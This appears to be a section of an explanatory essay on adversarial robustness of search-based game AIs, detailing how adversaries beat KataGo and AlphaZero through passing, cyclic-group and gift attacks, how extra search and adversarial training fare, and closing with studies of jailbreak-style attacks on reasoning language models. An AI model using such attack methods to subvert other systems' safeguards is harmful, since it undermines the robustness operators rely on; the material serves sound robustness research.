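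Testers can check an attack method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Timbers and colleagues' method found 93% and 97% of the true exploitability against learned players in two such games. This makes the method credible, but it does not show how much it misses in chess or Go.

Tseng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robustness that such a test could measure. A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if training a successful attacker takes a lot of compute, and high inference-compute robustness if extra search efficiently overcomes its weaknesses. Inference-compute robustness corresponds to the slope of the worst-case curve.

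Measuring a win rate near 95% takes little computation, since 50 games give a margin of error of about six percentage points. Nearly all the computation goes into training the attackers, and if the engine searches four times as much, each training game takes about four times as much computation. The curve should therefore report the number of training games as well as the total computation. If only the computation per game rises, the attack takes more computation to develop but is no harder to learn.

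## What happens to an adversary's win rate when its target searches more?

Researchers have come closest to measuring a worst-case curve in Go. Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo and tested each at a range of KataGo's search budgets. One attack stopped working once KataGo used a few dozen visits per move, but the other still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million.

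Both adversaries are AlphaZero-style programs with small neural networks that started from random play. They trained only against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from their own moves so that they would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network but does not need to see its parameters.

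Wang and colleagues began training against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a program that loses every game has little to learn from. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they replaced the victim with a stronger version. Late in the second adversary's training, they also kept doubling the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The adversaries play Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both of them. The second adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It does not win by searching more than its victim. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help.

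### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules in these experiments, a player scores its own stones and the empty areas that only its stones surround, and most stray enemy stones stay on the board during scoring. The first adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, ending the game with its stray stones in place, so most of KataGo's territory did not count.

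Without search, KataGo lost to this attack in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that human players would remove the stray stones before counting, and that KataGo would then win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under rules that count the board without removing those stones, and that they had configured it to play by those rules.

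A small amount of search defeats the attack. The adversary won all 160 test games against KataGo without search, but it won only 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move and could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. The drop at 8 visits occurred partly because the adversary still modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search as well, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Doubling the visits from 8 to 16 thus gained KataGo about 770 Elo points against this adversary.

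The likely reason is that the refutation is only two plies deep. If KataGo's search tries a pass for itself and then a pass for its opponent, it reaches the end of the game and gets the exact result, so the value network's error no longer matters. Search weakened cruder attacks just as quickly. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random moves, but was much harder to exploit with 4 visits.

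Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The passing adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary against it.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing stones. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves for much of this time, but it usually doesn't, and it loses the game because of the capture.

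The table shows the results against KataGo's Latest network, without the ban on passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Search threads | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Adversary's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | above 99.6% | – |
| 4,096 | 1 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% | 623 |
| 1 million | 10 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% | 263 |
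| 10 million | 1,024 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% | 164 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Between 4,096 and 10 million visits, KataGo doubled its search 11.25 times and reduced the adversary's lead by 459 points. It therefore gained

459 / 11.25 ≈ 41 Elo points per doubling

against this opponent. The 95% interval runs from about 30 to 52 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50-game match at 10 million visits. The last step alone, from 82% to 72%, could easily be chance.

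Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gains far more from each doubling of visits than it does against the adversary, about 240 Elo points at low visit counts and an estimated 148 for an older network between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. If KataGo had also gained 148 points per doubling against the adversary, the adversary's win rate would have dropped to 50% at about 76,000 visits, 4% at a million and 0.25% at ten million.

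At the measured rate of 41 Elo points per doubling of visits, KataGo would need about 130 trillion visits per move to limit the adversary to winning 1% of games. At 10 million visits per hour, one move would take more than a thousand years. Nobody knows whether the rate stays constant that far, but the calculation shows that a few more doublings would achieve little.

The measured gain from extra search may be too small because the number of threads also changed. KataGo used one thread at 4,096 visits but 1,024 threads at ten million. With more threads, it runs more visits in parallel, which usually weakens play for a given number of visits, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with ten million visits on a single thread.

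### Why does KataGo notice the danger so late?

For most of a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network may work out a group's liberties by passing information between neighbouring stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. It would then rate the ring as very safe however few liberties remain. Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break the ring could greatly change many KataGo networks' evaluations, even though it barely affected the real position.

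Search can correct this error only by reaching positions that the network evaluates accurately, and those come at or just before the capture. Suppose a losing move has had 10,000 visits. In 9,900 of them, the search stopped before the capture, where the network estimates a 99% chance of winning. In the other 100, it reached the capture and found a loss. The average is still 98%, so the move looks excellent.

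The search is also unlikely to reach the capture often. Lan and colleagues put the average number of legal moves in Go at about 150, which gives about 3.4 million possible sequences of three plies and 2.6 × 10^17 of eight. The policy network normally narrows the search to a small fraction of these. But here it shares most of its layers with the value network that rates the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to favor the moves that attack or save the ring.

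A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team examined games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits in those positions to see how much search it would need to solve them. The table shows how many it solved, first in a set of ten and then in six where the capture was only three moves away.

| Visits | Solved, out of ten | Solved, out of six with a nearby capture |
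|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Extra search clearly helps in these positions. In the set of ten, each doubling of search corrected about 18% of the remaining mistakes on average. The figure for Leela's weak network in four-piece chess endgames was higher, at 32%, although ten positions allow only a rough comparison. With 5,000 visits, KataGo solved none of the six positions in which the capture was only three moves away. The last of the six took between 1 and 2.5 million visits to solve.

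The set of ten came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The final version had faced much deeper searches and set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a victim that searched much less. The difference is statistically significant, based on 25 games of each kind.

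Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### How much of the decline is the adversary's own fault?

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this could happen without KataGo getting any better at evaluating the rings. The adversary models KataGo as playing directly from its policy network, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings for unrelated reasons. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike mushrooms, without being any better at recognising the poisonous ones.

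The position tests show that KataGo's judgement improves with search, but the adversary's poor predictions also explain part of the decline in its win rate. In five of its nine losses at a million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Simulating 100 visits was enough in three positions, while one needed 100,000. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

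An older version of the adversary won fewer games as KataGo's search increased, but it won every test game when it simulated that search in full. A full simulation multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits, so it is impractical when KataGo searches deeply.

The measured win rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. A person can also carry out the attack. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each used 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

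### AlphaZero and positions with added stones

Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero with a similar method. Wang and colleagues, citing a later version of that work, report that the attacker won 90% of its Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero had 800 visits. If playing without search counts as one visit, AlphaZero gained about 28 Elo points against the attacker with each doubling of visits. Against copies of itself, the fully trained AlphaZero gained about 240 points per doubling from 800 simulations upwards.

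In an early version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues describe an exploit that resembles the passing attack. The attacker waited until the board was nearly full, AlphaZero passed, and the attacker won the count because its dead stones were still on the board. Unlike the passing attack on KataGo, this one worked at every search budget they tested, though the attacker took longer to learn it when AlphaZero searched more.

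AlphaZero's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search rarely looked at it. Its value network also rated the position after the pass as a certain win for AlphaZero. In one case the search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway. A search can therefore miss a refutation a few plies away, or find it too late, if the policy network gives the refuting move a low probability.

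Lan and colleagues changed the position instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones to positions from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, using a stronger version of KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the stones made no real difference to who was winning. In the value attack, they looked for a change that made KataGo's estimated chance of winning wrong by at least 50 percentage points. In the policy attack, they looked for one that made it choose a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least that much. The table shows the share of games in which each attack succeeded.

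| KataGo's simulations | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages measure how often an attack fooled KataGo at least once in a game, not how often an adversary won. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, so KataGo could handle nearly all of them correctly and still fail. The 68% also represents only 13 games.

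Searching with 50 simulations gives the target some protection, but a handful of simulations gives almost none. With one added stone, the policy attack succeeded 100% of the time against a target using 5 simulations, compared with 84% against the network alone.

Extra search also made the remaining mistakes subtler. Amateur players could confirm all of the bad moves made by a network alone, but only 70% of those made with search.

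Wang and colleagues consider the altered positions unrealistic, since an attacker who could place KataGo's stones could just make it play terrible moves. Lan and colleagues' experiment shows that such blind spots are common, but not that an opponent could reach them, and they acknowledge that they had no way to steer KataGo into these positions through normal play.

### Networks trained to resist the attacks

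In December 2022, David Wu began including positions with rings in KataGo's training. Including them in 0.1% of training games or fewer was enough to stop the original adversary. Against a May 2023 network playing without search, the unchanged adversary won only 6% of games. It won none of 400 games when that network used 1,600 visits.

The defence was much weaker against attackers that could adapt. With further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

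Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later KataGo networks. They also built a more heavily defended network over nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained a new version of KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary to beat that version. With at least 16 visits per move, each defended version usually beat all the earlier adversaries.

One of their new adversaries exploits a different weakness with what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, a superhuman setting, but won less often at higher visit counts.

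Some of the new cyclic attacks also won less often as KataGo searched more, but others did not. The last column of the table gives KataGo's gain per doubling, calculated as above from the two win rates in each row.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Win rate at the lower budget | Win rate at the higher budget | KataGo's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
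| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine rounds of defence | "Atari" | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine rounds of defence | "Stall" | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

Against the last two adversaries, KataGo gained at least as much from each doubling as it normally does against other opponents. Against the first four, it gained only 30 to 70 points. This gap is too large to be explained by either the different search budgets of the two groups or the fact that the 17.5% comes from only 40 games.

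In the fading attacks, the gift, atari and stall adversaries used 600 visits to KataGo's 512. The extra search doesn't fully explain their wins, because they still won 55% to 91% of games with only 64 visits. Without any search, they won 13% to 29%.

The table also shows that testing with too few adversaries can be misleading. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the heavily defended network at 65,536 visits. Tests with only the atari and stall adversaries would have suggested that the same network was nearly safe at about 4,000 visits.

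Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would still work against more search. Most of the new adversaries had trained against victims using no more than about 1,000 visits, whether or not they later succeeded at 65,536 visits. Adversaries that started from an attack that already worked against deep search tended to do better, but the stall adversary also started from one and still failed. The original cyclic adversary made little progress against a searching KataGo for several hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), then quickly learned to beat it, so an attack that has stopped improving is weak evidence that KataGo is safe.

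Tseng and colleagues judge inference-compute robustness by comparing how extra search changes the engine's results against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search budget is fixed. The engine lacks this robustness if its results improve much more slowly against the adversary.

By this standard, none of the defended networks was robust against the strongest adversaries, though they were fairly robust against the gift and atari attacks. The standard may be somewhat strict, because self-play may exaggerate the value of search. But KataGo normally gains several times as much from extra search as it does against the strongest cyclic attacks, so a modest exaggeration would not change the conclusion.

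Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, and many people suspected that this caused its trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After further training, the cyclic adversary won 78% of games against this program when the program used 65,536 visits, a setting at which it was estimated to be slightly stronger than the best humans. They now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness.

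Wang and colleagues call search "a valid tool for improving robustness" but do not expect it to make an engine fully robust on its own, and the evidence supports both points. Search quickly defeats attacks when it can easily find the refutation, and it makes other attacks harder to carry out. But KataGo still loses a large share of its games against the strongest cyclic attacks, even with search budgets that make it far too slow for normal play.

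### Do language models become more robust when they reason for longer?

In 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied a similar question in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much computation the models used before answering. With more computation, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had not been trained specifically to resist these attacks. Later that year, Tong Wu and colleagues responded with *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not access the model's intermediate reasoning. When the attacker could, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because it gave them more opportunities to produce something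 harmful before answering.
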